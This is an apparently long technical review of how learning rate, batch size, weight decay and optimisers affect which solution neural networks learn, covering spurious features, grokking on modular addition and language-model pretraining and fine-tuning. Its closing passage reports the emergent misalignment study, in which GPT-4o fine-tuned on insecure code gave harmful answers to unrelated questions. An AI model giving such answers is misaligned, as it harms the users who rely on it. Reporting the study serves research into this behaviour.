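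In these experiments, the networks with the best test accuracy were those in which conflicting examples had at some point made up the largest share of a batch's loss. This correlation is strong, but the learning rate could affect both quantities separately. A better test is focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies well. With focal loss, accuracy on Colored MNIST reached 91.8 per cent, nearly as high as with a large learning rate. On MNIST-CIFAR it reached only 40.4 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent with a large learning rate. Giving more weight to hard examples therefore seems to explain part of the effect.

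The explanation is about large steps, so it doesn't directly explain why small batches work almost as well. Small batches may work because a conflicting example can cause a much larger update at the same learning rate, since it makes up a third of a batch of three but only a hundredth of a batch of 100.

### Weak features that every example shares

A large learning rate can also help a network learn a useful feature when no examples conflict. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) study data in which every example contains a weak feature, which they compare to an object's shape, and most also contain a strong one, which they compare to the background. A network that has learned only the strong feature does no better than chance on test examples that lack it.

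The effect appears even with a single training example that contains both features and has a target of 1. Let f be the network's output, and let a and b be a hidden unit's responses to the strong and weak features. Each hidden unit squares its positive inputs, so one step of training gives

a ← a (1 + c_a (1 − f))

b ← b (1 + c_b (1 − f))

where c_a and c_b are proportional to the learning rate and to the squared length of each feature. In the experiment of Lu and colleagues, the features had lengths of 2 and 0.4, so c_a was 25 times c_b.

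At a small learning rate, f rises smoothly to 1 and learning stops. By the time a has grown a hundredfold, b has grown by only about 20 per cent. At a large learning rate, f keeps overshooting 1. With the paper's value of η = 1.2, c_a is 1.2, and f alternates between about 0.53 and 1.30 while b is still small. The shortfall of 0.47 must be larger than the overshoot of 0.30 because a returns to the same value every two steps, and a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. The percentage changes in b are so small that this asymmetry hardly matters, so the larger shortfall makes b grow by about 0.8 per cent every two steps, or tenfold in about 600 steps.

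An experiment with 16 training examples, two of them without the strong feature, confirmed this. At a learning rate of 1.2 the network gradually learned the weak feature, but at 0.1 its response to that feature stayed about as small as at the start.

This mechanism needs no noise, so it depends on η rather than η/B. But the runs don't have equal losses. The theorem assumes that, on examples with the strong feature, the output stays at least 0.2 away from the target at every step, so the large-rate run never fits its data. Lowering the learning rate later would presumably let it fit the data while keeping the weak feature, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

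Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe a linear model that must fit its training data poorly to predict test data well. Suppose the one training input has a signal of size 10 and irrelevant components with a total squared length of 1,000. A single step from zero that fits this example exactly gives a test error of 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A step ten times as large lowers the test error to 0.09, but its training error is 81. In such a model, comparing learning rates at equal training loss would hide the benefit of the higher rate.

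### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

Large steps also affect how quickly a network learns different groups of examples. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network with full-batch gradient descent to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tracked four groups of 50 images each:

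- typical images of each class,
- ambiguous images near the boundary between the classes,
- images that they had made more extreme by shifting them away from the other class,
- typical images with the wrong label.

The experiment split the run into two copies when the sharpness first reached 2/η. One copy kept the learning rate η and stayed at the edge of stability. The other trained at half that rate, which doubled its stability limit, so it stayed below the edge for a while. The experiment compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps, to account for the second copy's shorter steps.

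The copy at the edge learned the extreme and mislabelled images faster, and the typical and ambiguous ones more slowly. The theory of Damian and colleagues explains how this can happen. At the edge, oscillations add a push of −(α/β)∇λ to the ordinary downhill motion, where λ is the sharpness. This push changes the loss ℓ of a group of examples at a rate of

−(α/β) ∇ℓ·∇λ

It therefore helps a group only if moving towards lower sharpness also lowers that group's loss. Kwag and colleagues could not measure this product directly, so they measured the size of each group's gradient and how closely it aligned with the direction of greatest curvature.

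Two controls tested these factors separately. One shifted the extreme images by the same distance but in random directions, so their gradients no longer lined up, and the advantage largely disappeared. The other replaced squared error with cross-entropy. The gradients of the extreme images then shrank as the network became confident about them, and only the mislabelled images still benefited. Similar trade-offs appeared with other architectures, with momentum, and with SGD at a batch size of 128. The main experiment used full batches, so gradient noise can't have caused its result.

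Barsbey and colleagues' conflicting examples resemble the mislabelled images, because a network that relies on the spurious feature sees them as one class when their label is another. The edge of stability might therefore help a network learn them even without noise. However, Kwag and colleagues did not test spurious features, and their experiment shows a change in the order of learning rather than a different function at equal loss. When they halved the learning rate well after the sharpness had levelled off, the two copies ended up much alike. The trade-off also weakened with more classes. With five or ten classes from a low-resolution version of ImageNet, every group did better in the copy that left the edge.

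## Can the learning rate change which algorithm a small network learns?

Tests on filtered or altered images show which features a classifier relies on, but not how it computes its answer. For some small arithmetic tasks, researchers can work out the network's method from its weights. The most studied is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers below a modulus M and keeps the remainder after division by M. There are only M² pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

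### Adding with waves

Suppose the modulus is 59 and the numbers are a = 40 and b = 30, so the right answer is 11. A network can find it by treating the numbers as angles on a clock face with 59 hours. A wave of frequency k gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The right answer, c = 11, scores 1 at every frequency. But at k = 1 the neighbouring answer, 12, scores 0.994, so a small error could make the network choose 12 instead. Networks therefore add the scores of several waves. In one network, Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. When those three waves are added, the right answer scores 3, the answer 12 scores 0.69, and no wrong answer scores above 1.94.

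To compute these scores, the network has to multiply. With w = 2πk/59,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Hidden units that square their inputs can compute the products, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. One unit receives cos(wa) + cos(wb), another receives cos(wa) − cos(wb), and the output layer subtracts the second square from the first. This method is called the Fourier solution because a Fourier transform of the weights into such a unit shows a single frequency.

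A memorising network works like a lookup table. One hidden unit might respond only to the pair (40, 30) and raise the score of 11. That unit is useless for the pair (41, 30), whereas the waves work for every pair. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, calculates that 2M − 2 hidden units are enough for an exact Fourier solution with modulus M, if the weights may be complex numbers. A table with one unit per pair needs M² units, so for a modulus of 127 it needs 16,129 units, compared with 252 for the Fourier solution. A network can also memorise with fewer than M² units, by fitting its output weights to the random activity of an untrained hidden layer.

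Both methods can fit the training pairs perfectly. Unlike the colour and shape detectors, they give different results on ordinary held-out data, so a test on unseen pairs is enough to tell them apart.

### The first phase diagrams

Networks trained on such tasks often grok, generalising long after they have memorised the training pairs. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped how this depends on learning rate and weight decay. They sorted runs by when accuracy passed 90 per cent:

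| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes, less than 1,000 steps after training accuracy |
| Grokking | yes | yes, but later than that |
| Memorisation | yes | no |
| Confusion | no | no |

Their simplest network gives each number a trainable position, adds the two positions, and passes the sum to a decoder. Training may arrange the positions so that those of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 then also gets 5 + 9 right, even if that pair was not in the training data.

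Liu and colleagues gave the positions and the decoder separate learning rates. With a fast decoder and slowly moving positions, the network memorised. With a very slow decoder and fast-moving positions, it generalised, but only after a long time. It did best when the positions moved somewhat faster than the decoder learned. They then trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, varying the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and drew a comparable diagram.

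These diagrams show that the learning rate can affect whether a network generalises within a fixed number of steps. But the phases describe only accuracy and timing, so they don't identify which algorithm a network learned, and a run in the memorisation phase might have generalised if training had continued past step 100,000. The balance between decoder and positions also depends on two learning rates, whereas most training uses one.

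### Near the data threshold

Tian gives more direct evidence, along with a theory of what each hidden unit learns. In this theory, the output layer first fits the training labels using the hidden layer's random activity. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer then makes each unit increase a quantity called its energy:

E = ½ Σ_c [ Σ (hᵢ − h̄) ]²

Here hᵢ is the unit's activity on training pair i and h̄ is its average activity over all training pairs. The inner sum covers the pairs whose answer is c. A unit has high energy if its activity depends strongly on the right answer.

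Tian proves that if the training set contains every pair, the hidden units square their inputs, and the modulus M is odd, then every local maximum of the energy is a single-frequency wave. The energy is M/16 at each of these maxima. A random sample of pairs preserves them if it contains at least on the order of M log M pairs. As a share of all pairs, this is proportional to log(M)/M, which is about 3.6 times smaller for a modulus of 127 than for 23. In the extreme case where all the training pairs have the same answer, every maximum corresponds to memorisation.

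Between these extremes, maxima of both kinds can exist, and the learning rate can affect which kind a unit reaches. Tian trained networks on 3,225 pairs, 20 per cent of those possible with a modulus of 127. With Adam, the networks reached Fourier solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorising solutions with much higher energy at 0.005. According to Tian, small steps keep the weights within the basin of a Fourier solution, while large steps carry them out of it and towards higher maxima.

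This is a large effect for only a 2.5-fold change in learning rate. It is also the opposite of most results for image classifiers, where higher learning rates usually favoured the more useful feature. It doesn't obviously follow from the equilibrium temperature account, and is closer to the freezing account, because a run that can't leave its first basin isn't at equilibrium.

In a broader comparison with moduli of 23, 71 and 127 and 15 random seeds, small learning rates were more likely to lead to generalising solutions near the data threshold, but did not always do so. The comparisons vary the learning rate but not the batch size, so they don't separate the effect of step size from that of noise. Although a network that has memorised its training pairs fits them well, the energies don't show whether the two kinds of run reached the same training loss.

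A large initial learning rate can also help networks grok without weight decay, as Gromov observed and Tian later confirmed. In Tian's theory, a large rate at the start strengthens the useful part of the gradient before the output layer has fitted the labels. So the effect of a high learning rate may depend on when in training it is used and how much data there is.

### When the learning rate changes only the speed

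Other experiments found no such change in outcome. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, using half of all input pairs. Xu tested six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, with three seeds for each combination of operation and learning rate, for a total of 108 runs. The transformers grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² at every learning rate, but never grokked a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

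The learning rate did change how long the networks took to generalise. Averaged over the four operations, they took about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate, 2,700 at 0.001 and 200 at the highest. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives about 4.1, 2.7 and 2.0, so the product only halves when the learning rate rises more than 300-fold. This is what we would expect if the runs followed similar paths at different speeds. But Xu judged the sweep by test accuracy, so networks trained at different rates might still have used different algorithms.

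All of these runs used a strong weight decay of 1.0. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) also varied the weight decay, using four values from 0.1 to 3. It trained networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with three widths, four training-set sizes and four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03. With weight decay of at least 1.0, nearly every run grokked at any learning rate. At 0.1, fewer than 60 per cent did, and the learning rate affected whether they grokked. Each training step used the full batch, so sampling noise can't explain these results.

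Some of the runs that failed to grok may simply have been slow, because Kataria stopped each run after 150,000 steps. Kataria also used only one seed for each setting. Among the runs that did grok, the time to grok was roughly proportional to η^−0.50 λ^−0.64, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. By this formula, lowering the weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes grokking take 4.4 times as long, and lowering the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.001 makes it take 5.5 times as long. Both changes together make it take about 24 times as long, enough to push many runs past the limit. Another problem was divergence, which occurred in 28 runs with high learning rates and low weight decay.

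The three studies are consistent if the learning rate can select a solution only when more than one is stable. Memorising solutions tend to have larger weights. In 14 runs that Kataria followed closely, the length of the weight vector had fallen to a median of 42 per cent of its earlier value by the time the network generalised. Strong weight decay would therefore make it hard for a network to stay at a memorising solution, and the learning rate would change little except the speed. More training data also favours the Fourier solution. Xu trained on half of all pairs and Kataria on at least 30 per cent, while Tian's clearest result comes from 20 per cent, near the threshold.

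This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require an experiment that varies the amount of data, the weight decay and the learning rate together, and gives slow runs enough time to finish.

### Clocks, pizzas and the number of waves

Comparing networks that memorise with networks that generalise is a limited test of whether training settings change a network's algorithm. A stricter test would compare networks that all answer every pair correctly. The "clock" and "pizza" networks of Zhong and colleagues come closest to providing that comparison.

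A clock network adds angles, so its score for an answer depends only on a + b − c. A pizza network averages two points on the circle, which multiplies the score of each wave by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)|

If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and this factor is close to zero. With k = 1 and numbers 29 apart, it is 0.027. A pizza network therefore needs several waves, so that pairs with a small factor for one wave have a larger factor for another. The network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 was a pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, it answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

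Networks can be classified automatically by dividing how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b by how much it varies among all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network.

They then varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. At zero strength, both numbers always contributed equally. Weak attention led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. They trained all of these transformers with AdamW on the full batch, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. Because the optimiser's settings stayed the same, they can't have caused the switch, and the experiment doesn't show whether changing them could.

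A network with full attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually disappeared. The learning rate could therefore affect the final algorithm, for example by making some networks settle earlier than others, but no result here shows that it does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also object that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different learning rules. On addition modulo 31, networks trained by backpropagation with Adam needed an average of 6.7 of their strongest frequencies to recover 95 per cent of their full test accuracy, while networks trained with a rule called DFC needed 9.3. This difference is substantial because a modulus of 31 allows only 15 distinct frequencies. But the measure that separates clocks from pizzas was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and every rule, far from the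 pizza range. The learning rule changed how many frequencies the networks used but not, by this measure, the type of algorithm. Changing the learning rate is a much smaller intervention, so we might expect its effect to be smaller too.

According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it adopts. If two runs start from different weights and end with different frequencies, their learning rates may not be the reason.

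### Equal error, different functions

Outside arithmetic, it is harder to identify the algorithm a network runs, but researchers can still compare the functions networks learn. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a share price's variation the next day, based on its variation over the previous 100 days. They combined four architectures with three optimisers: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They tested the networks on 564,795 held-out observations of large American companies.

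Such data are so noisy that many different predictors have almost the same error. To measure the effect of the optimiser, the researchers trained networks with each optimiser from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. The table gives their results for a fully connected network, on a scale where the typical forecast error is 0.627. The last column gives the typical difference between runs with the same optimiser but different starting weights, for whichever of the two optimisers varied more.

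| Optimisers | Difference in error | Difference in predictions | Difference between starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 0.00002 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| SGD and Muon | 0.00155 | 0.079 | 0.018 |
| Adam and Muon | 0.00153 | 0.055 | 0.007 |

In eleven of twelve such comparisons across the four architectures, changing the optimiser changed the predictions at least 1.3 times as much as changing the starting weights did. The exception was the transformer, where switching between Adam and Muon changed the predictions no more than changing the starting weights did.

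Convolutional networks trained with different optimisers learned functions that responded differently to a sudden jump in the latest day's variation, especially a large one. Among recurrent networks, which process the days in sequence, those trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to earlier days.

These differences also affected trading decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used each network's predictions to sort shares into five groups by expected variation, and updated the groups daily. For the group with the highest expected variation, 16.3 per cent of the portfolio was replaced each day when the predictions came from a fully connected network trained with SGD, and 10.5 per cent when they came from one trained with Muon. The two portfolios had nearly the same return relative to risk before trading costs.

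This is strong evidence that networks with equal error can compute different functions, and that the training procedure helps determine which one they learn. It is much weaker evidence about learning rate, because each optimiser had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay. The fully connected network used a learning rate of 0.05 with SGD and 0.0002 with Adam.

One further experiment did change the settings of a single optimiser. The researchers trained a fully connected network with SGD, then trained three copies of it for another 20 epochs. One copy kept its settings, one had its learning rate divided by ten, and one had its batch size doubled. Compared with the unchanged copy, the low-rate copy's predictions differed by 0.055 and the large-batch copy's by 0.024. But the losses on the fitted data also differed, at 0.4406 for the unchanged copy, 0.4320 for the low-rate copy and 0.4371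 for the large-batch copy. Some of the change in predictions therefore probably reflects a closer fit to the data rather than a choice between equally good solutions.

### The missing experiment

There is little evidence that learning rate changes a network's algorithm. It comes mainly from Tian's networks, which switched between a method that generalises and one that doesn't, and did so only near the minimum amount of data. Zhong and colleagues compared algorithms that all get every answer right, but kept the optimiser's settings fixed. None of these studies varied the learning rate or batch size and then checked which algorithm the successful networks used. There is even less evidence for batch size, because two of the modular-addition experiments used full batches throughout and Xu's sweep kept the batch size at 512.

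The missing experiment would take little compute by current standards. Researchers would train networks on modular addition from the same starting weights and on the same training pairs, varying the learning rate and batch size separately and then together. They would train each network to the same training loss and keep those that answered every pair correctly. For each of these, they would record which frequencies it used, how many it needed, and whether its algorithm resembled the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm.

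Raising the learning rate and batch size together, at constant η/B for SGD or roughly constant η/√B for Adam, would help separate the effect of step size from the effect of noise. The experiment should include low weight decay and training sets near the data threshold, because the learning rate seems most likely to matter there. Comparing the results with randomly sampled networks that also solve the task would show whether an algorithm is common because of the optimiser or because many settings of the weights produce it.

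## Do language models with equal pretraining loss differ because of their training settings?

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Most experiments in earlier sections trained networks on the same examples many times, but a language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. This removes some of the ways noise could influence what the model learns.

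A classifier that sees Colored MNIST many times can rely on colour and memorise the exceptions, and a high learning rate seems to prevent this. A language model that sees each text once has little chance to memorise it, so gradient noise has little memorisation to prevent. The model also never comes close to a perfect fit, where gradient noise would vanish. Because every batch is new, the training loss also estimates the loss on unseen text from the same sources.

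A network could still reach more than one solution. For example, a stream of fresh coloured shapes might contain no red triangles, so the network could learn either colour or shape.

### One path or several?

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) distinguish two possibilities. The first is that batch size sends runs towards different functions. The second, which they call the golden path hypothesis, is that all runs follow roughly the path that noiseless gradient descent would take, and noise only slows them down and raises their loss.

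They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. Some runs repeated about 100 million tokens, and others used only fresh text. On repeated text, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. On fresh text, larger batches gave a lower loss for the same number of steps throughout training. Two image classifiers showed the same pattern. Because the runs were compared at equal numbers of steps, the large-batch runs had processed more text. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether the noise from small batches is useful in itself, but not of which batch size needs the least compute.

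Batch size could still affect which solution a model reaches if large batches led to a better region that small batches couldn't reach. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batch sizes of 64 and 512. After 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the way through the run, they raised the smaller batch size to 512 and left the learning rate unchanged. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as the run that had used 512 throughout, shifted to later steps. This showed that the small-batch run had been behind on the same curve rather than on a worse one. When they instead reduced the batch size from 512 to 64, the loss jumped, then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

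Models with equal loss can still make different predictions, so they also compared the models' predicted probabilities. They measured the distance between two models as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2. After the switch to large batches, the formerly noisy model was about as far from a low-noise model of equal loss as two low-noise models with different random seeds were from each other. Without the switch, the distance was larger.

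This is good evidence that changing the batch size doesn't lead pretraining to very different functions, at least for small models. But the comparison averages over familiar text, and models that differ only in their seed can behave very differently on unusual inputs, as the fifty copies of BERT described earlier did. The experiments also varied only the batch size, so they don't show whether changing the learning rate can lead to very different functions.

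### What determines the loss

The sudden drop in loss has a simple explanation in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They picture the loss as a valley with a river running along its floor:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here x is the position across the valley, y is the position along the river, c is the height of the river and a is the curvature of the valley. During training, the weights move slowly down the river while noise makes them bounce quickly between the sides of the valley.

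For SGD, the bouncing adds ησ²/(4B) to the loss in each valley direction, whatever the curvature. Liu and colleagues approximate Adam with an optimiser that moves each weight by η, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The added loss is then about 0.31ησ/√B per direction, so it depends on η/√B, the same combination as in the square-root rule.

They tested this on GPT-2-small by varying the learning rate at which a final 1,000-step decay ended. The validation loss was approximately

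3.145 + 110 η_final

except at very low final rates, where the decay was too fast for the bouncing to settle. By this formula, ending at 0.0001 instead of 0.0006 lowers the loss by 0.055. The cooling phase is short, so it probably moves the model only a little way down the river. Two models can therefore differ noticeably in loss while being at almost the same place along the river.

Noise could also affect where the model goes along the river, because bouncing pushes it towards wider stretches. The push is −½T a′(y)/a(y), where a′ is the slope of a. This is the negative of the slope of the free energy term ½T ln h from the earlier section. To test for this push, Liu and colleagues compared runs with stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 and the same final rate. The three loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the sum of the learning rates over all steps, with slightly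 lower losses at lower rates. The push was therefore close to zero, at least early in training. However, this test would miss a push towards a different region with the same loss.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a compatible rule by fitting loss curves. The loss depends mainly on the sum of the learning rates so far, and is lowered by an amount roughly proportional to how far the rate has fallen. Their full formula, fitted to at most three runs, accurately predicted the loss curves of other schedules.

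In August 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues reported an even closer match between runs in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They define the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the length of a weight matrix, treated as one long vector, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. They gave runs very different learning rate schedules, then rescaled the weights at every step so that the effective rate followed the same course in each run.

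The loss curves almost coincided. Across 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to one billion weights, the median gap in loss was 0.0025 and every gap was below 0.005. In one of these models, changing only the random starting weights produced a gap of 0.011, and changing only the order of the data produced a gap of 0.016. But the match depended on the architecture. Removing one kind of normalisation from the attention layers raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the adjustable scales in the remaining normalisation layers as well raised it to 0.018.

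Weight decay seems to affect the loss in the same way. When the researchers trained without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to match the effective rate, the loss curve followed that of a run with weight decay, with an average gap of 0.0048. This finding covers only loss, and two runs with the same loss curve could still respond differently to unusual inputs or to further training.

### Models that fine-tune better than their loss suggests

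Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested how the learning rate schedule used in pretraining affects the fine-tuned model. They pretrained models with one billion and eight billion weights, using either one of several decaying schedules or a constant learning rate after warm-up. They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, trying many learning rates.

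The table compares the model trained at a constant learning rate with the model trained on the best decaying schedule on each measure. Scores are averages over several benchmarks, and differences are in points. Mid-training is an extra stage of training on selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Training before fine-tuning | Weights | Difference in loss | Difference in score before fine-tuning | Difference in score after fine-tuning |
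|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Pretraining | 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 1 billion | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 8 billion | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 1 billion | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| The same, with mid-training | 1 billion | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

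In all six comparisons, the constant-rate model had a higher loss and a lower score before fine-tuning, but a higher score afterwards. The gains are small, and a gain of 0.3 points would mean little on its own, but the consistency across comparisons makes chance a less likely explanation.

Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian. Decaying schedules led to a trace two to three times as high. Among the one-billion-weight models, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71. But this covers only seven schedules, and the single constant-rate model, which has a low trace and the highest score, may account for much of the correlation.

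Higher weight decay seems to have a similar effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained five groups of models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
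| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. The models trained with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one trained with 0.1, despite their higher pretraining losses.

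Han and colleagues also found that a simple linear classifier could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the hidden activity of models trained with more weight decay. Some of these models' attention matrices had a lower rank, meaning they used fewer independent directions. The gap between their training and validation loss was also smaller, which suggests that models memorise some of their text even in ordinary pretraining. Any of these differences could help with fine-tuning, but the experiments don't show which one does.

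These two studies may have found the same effect. Adam's steps have a length of about ηu, where u hardly depends on the size of the gradient. If the steps are perpendicular to the weight vector, they increase its squared length r² by η²u² per step, while a weight decay of λ reduces it by about 2ηλr². These balance when

r² = ηu²/(2λ), so η/r = √(2ηλ)/u

Tripling the weight decay would therefore raise the effective learning rate by a factor of about 1.7. Strong weight decay and a constant learning rate both keep the effective rate high late in training. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning pairs of models that were pretrained with different weight decay but the same effective rate throughout. If the models did equally well, the benefit of weight decay would come from its effect on the effective learning rate.

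### Better transfer at equal loss

The comparisons above mostly involve models with different losses. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with nearly equal loss, each with three billion weights and pretrained on the same data. Both used AdamW with the same learning rate and batch size, but one computed the gradient in a new way.

Standard training computes the gradients of several small batches at the same weights and averages them. Nexus makes a temporary copy of the model, updates the copy with a small step on each batch in turn, and uses the copy's total movement as the gradient. Each gradient after the first is computed at weights that the earlier batches have changed. On average, this also pushes the model towards weights where the gradients of different batches point the same way. The penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD also comes from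 taking batches one after another.

The Nexus model and the standard model had nearly equal pretraining losses, 1.602 and 1.606. But the Nexus model averaged 40.3 per cent accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.1 per cent for the standard model. On school mathematics problems, the Nexus model scored 59 per cent and the standard model 44 per cent. The Nexus model's average loss on the benchmark tasks was 0.032 lower, eight times the difference in pretraining loss.

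The accuracies fluctuate considerably. In a second pair of models with a different schedule, the Nexus model was 1.5 points less accurate at a checkpoint before fine-tuning and 2.0 points more accurate afterwards. Its benchmark loss was about 0.03 lower both times, so the benchmark losses are stronger evidence than the accuracies. They show that two models with almost equal pretraining loss can differ in what they have learned, but this difference comes from a change in the algorithm, not from the learning rate or batch size.

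Other changes made no such difference. The optimiser Muon reached a pretraining loss of 1.577, lower than AdamW's, and an average accuracy of 39.4 per cent. But when Chen and colleagues plotted benchmark loss against pretraining loss, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost overlapped. Normalising the gradient before passing it to Adam had no such effect either. In the share-price networks described earlier, by contrast, Muon and other optimisers led to different functions at similar error. The two results are compatible, because models with similar average benchmark loss could still differ in their individual predictions.

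The learning rate schedule also changed both losses together. Switching the AdamW model from a late decay to a gradual cosine decay lowered its pretraining loss from 1.606 to 1.526 and its benchmark loss from 1.633 to 1.572. This doesn't show whether the two schedules would lead to different benchmark losses at equal pretraining loss.

Chen and colleagues used a batch size of 256 throughout, so these comparisons don't show whether batch size matters at equal loss. The most direct evidence on that question is still from Vyas and colleagues, who compared predictions and found almost no effect.

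### Noise, cooling or unfinished training

The mid-training experiments of Yano and colleagues give the clearest evidence that lowering the learning rate matters. After pretraining at a constant rate, they continued training on the same new data, either keeping the rate constant or lowering it to zero. With the falling rate, the loss was 0.062 lower for the one-billion-weight model and 0.102 lower for the eight-billion-weight model, but the scores after fine-tuning were also lower, by 0.8 and 2.5 points. The difference in scores therefore arose in the last stage before fine-tuning. In the image classifiers of Barsbey and colleagues, by contrast, a high learning rate had nearly its full effect within the first 1,000 steps.

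Cooling may not be harmful in itself, however. Over the same number of steps, a learning rate that falls steadily to zero adds up to half as much as one held at its starting value. The constant-rate model may therefore have travelled farther down the river, with the extra loss from bouncing hiding its progress until fine-tuning at a lower rate cooled it. Researchers could test this by shortening the constant-rate stage until the sums of the learning rates match, then fine-tuning both models. If the constant-rate model still did better, cooling itself would be the more likely cause.

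Too little pretraining data is a less likely explanation, because the constant-rate model still had a 0.7-point advantage after two trillion tokens, about 100 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for a model with one billion weights. Training length does affect which weight decay works best, though. In OLMo-2, the value that gave the best results after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when the number of tokens per weight rose from 20 to 140. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models or very long runs, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.

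These schedule and weight decay comparisons did not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the temperature, so the role of gradient noise is still unclear. An experiment could separate them by cooling a model with larger batches instead of a lower learning rate. For Adam, the square-root rule implies that quadrupling the batch size cools a model about as much as halving the learning rate. If models cooled with larger batches were also harder to fine-tune, the lower temperature would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the likely cause would be the lower learning rate itself, perhaps because it raises the stability limit and lets the model move into sharper regions.

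## Do fine-tuning settings change how a language model behaves?

Fine-tuning data usually cover one kind of task, such as writing code or giving medical advice, and don't specify how the model should behave on other requests. Two fine-tuned models could therefore do the task equally well but respond differently to other requests, much as the colour and shape detectors disagree on a red triangle. The learning rate seems to affect these responses. But a lower rate moves the weights less in the same number of steps, so a model trained at a lower rate may behave differently because it reached a different solution or just because it trained less. To tell which, we have to compare models that have learned the task equally well.

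### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

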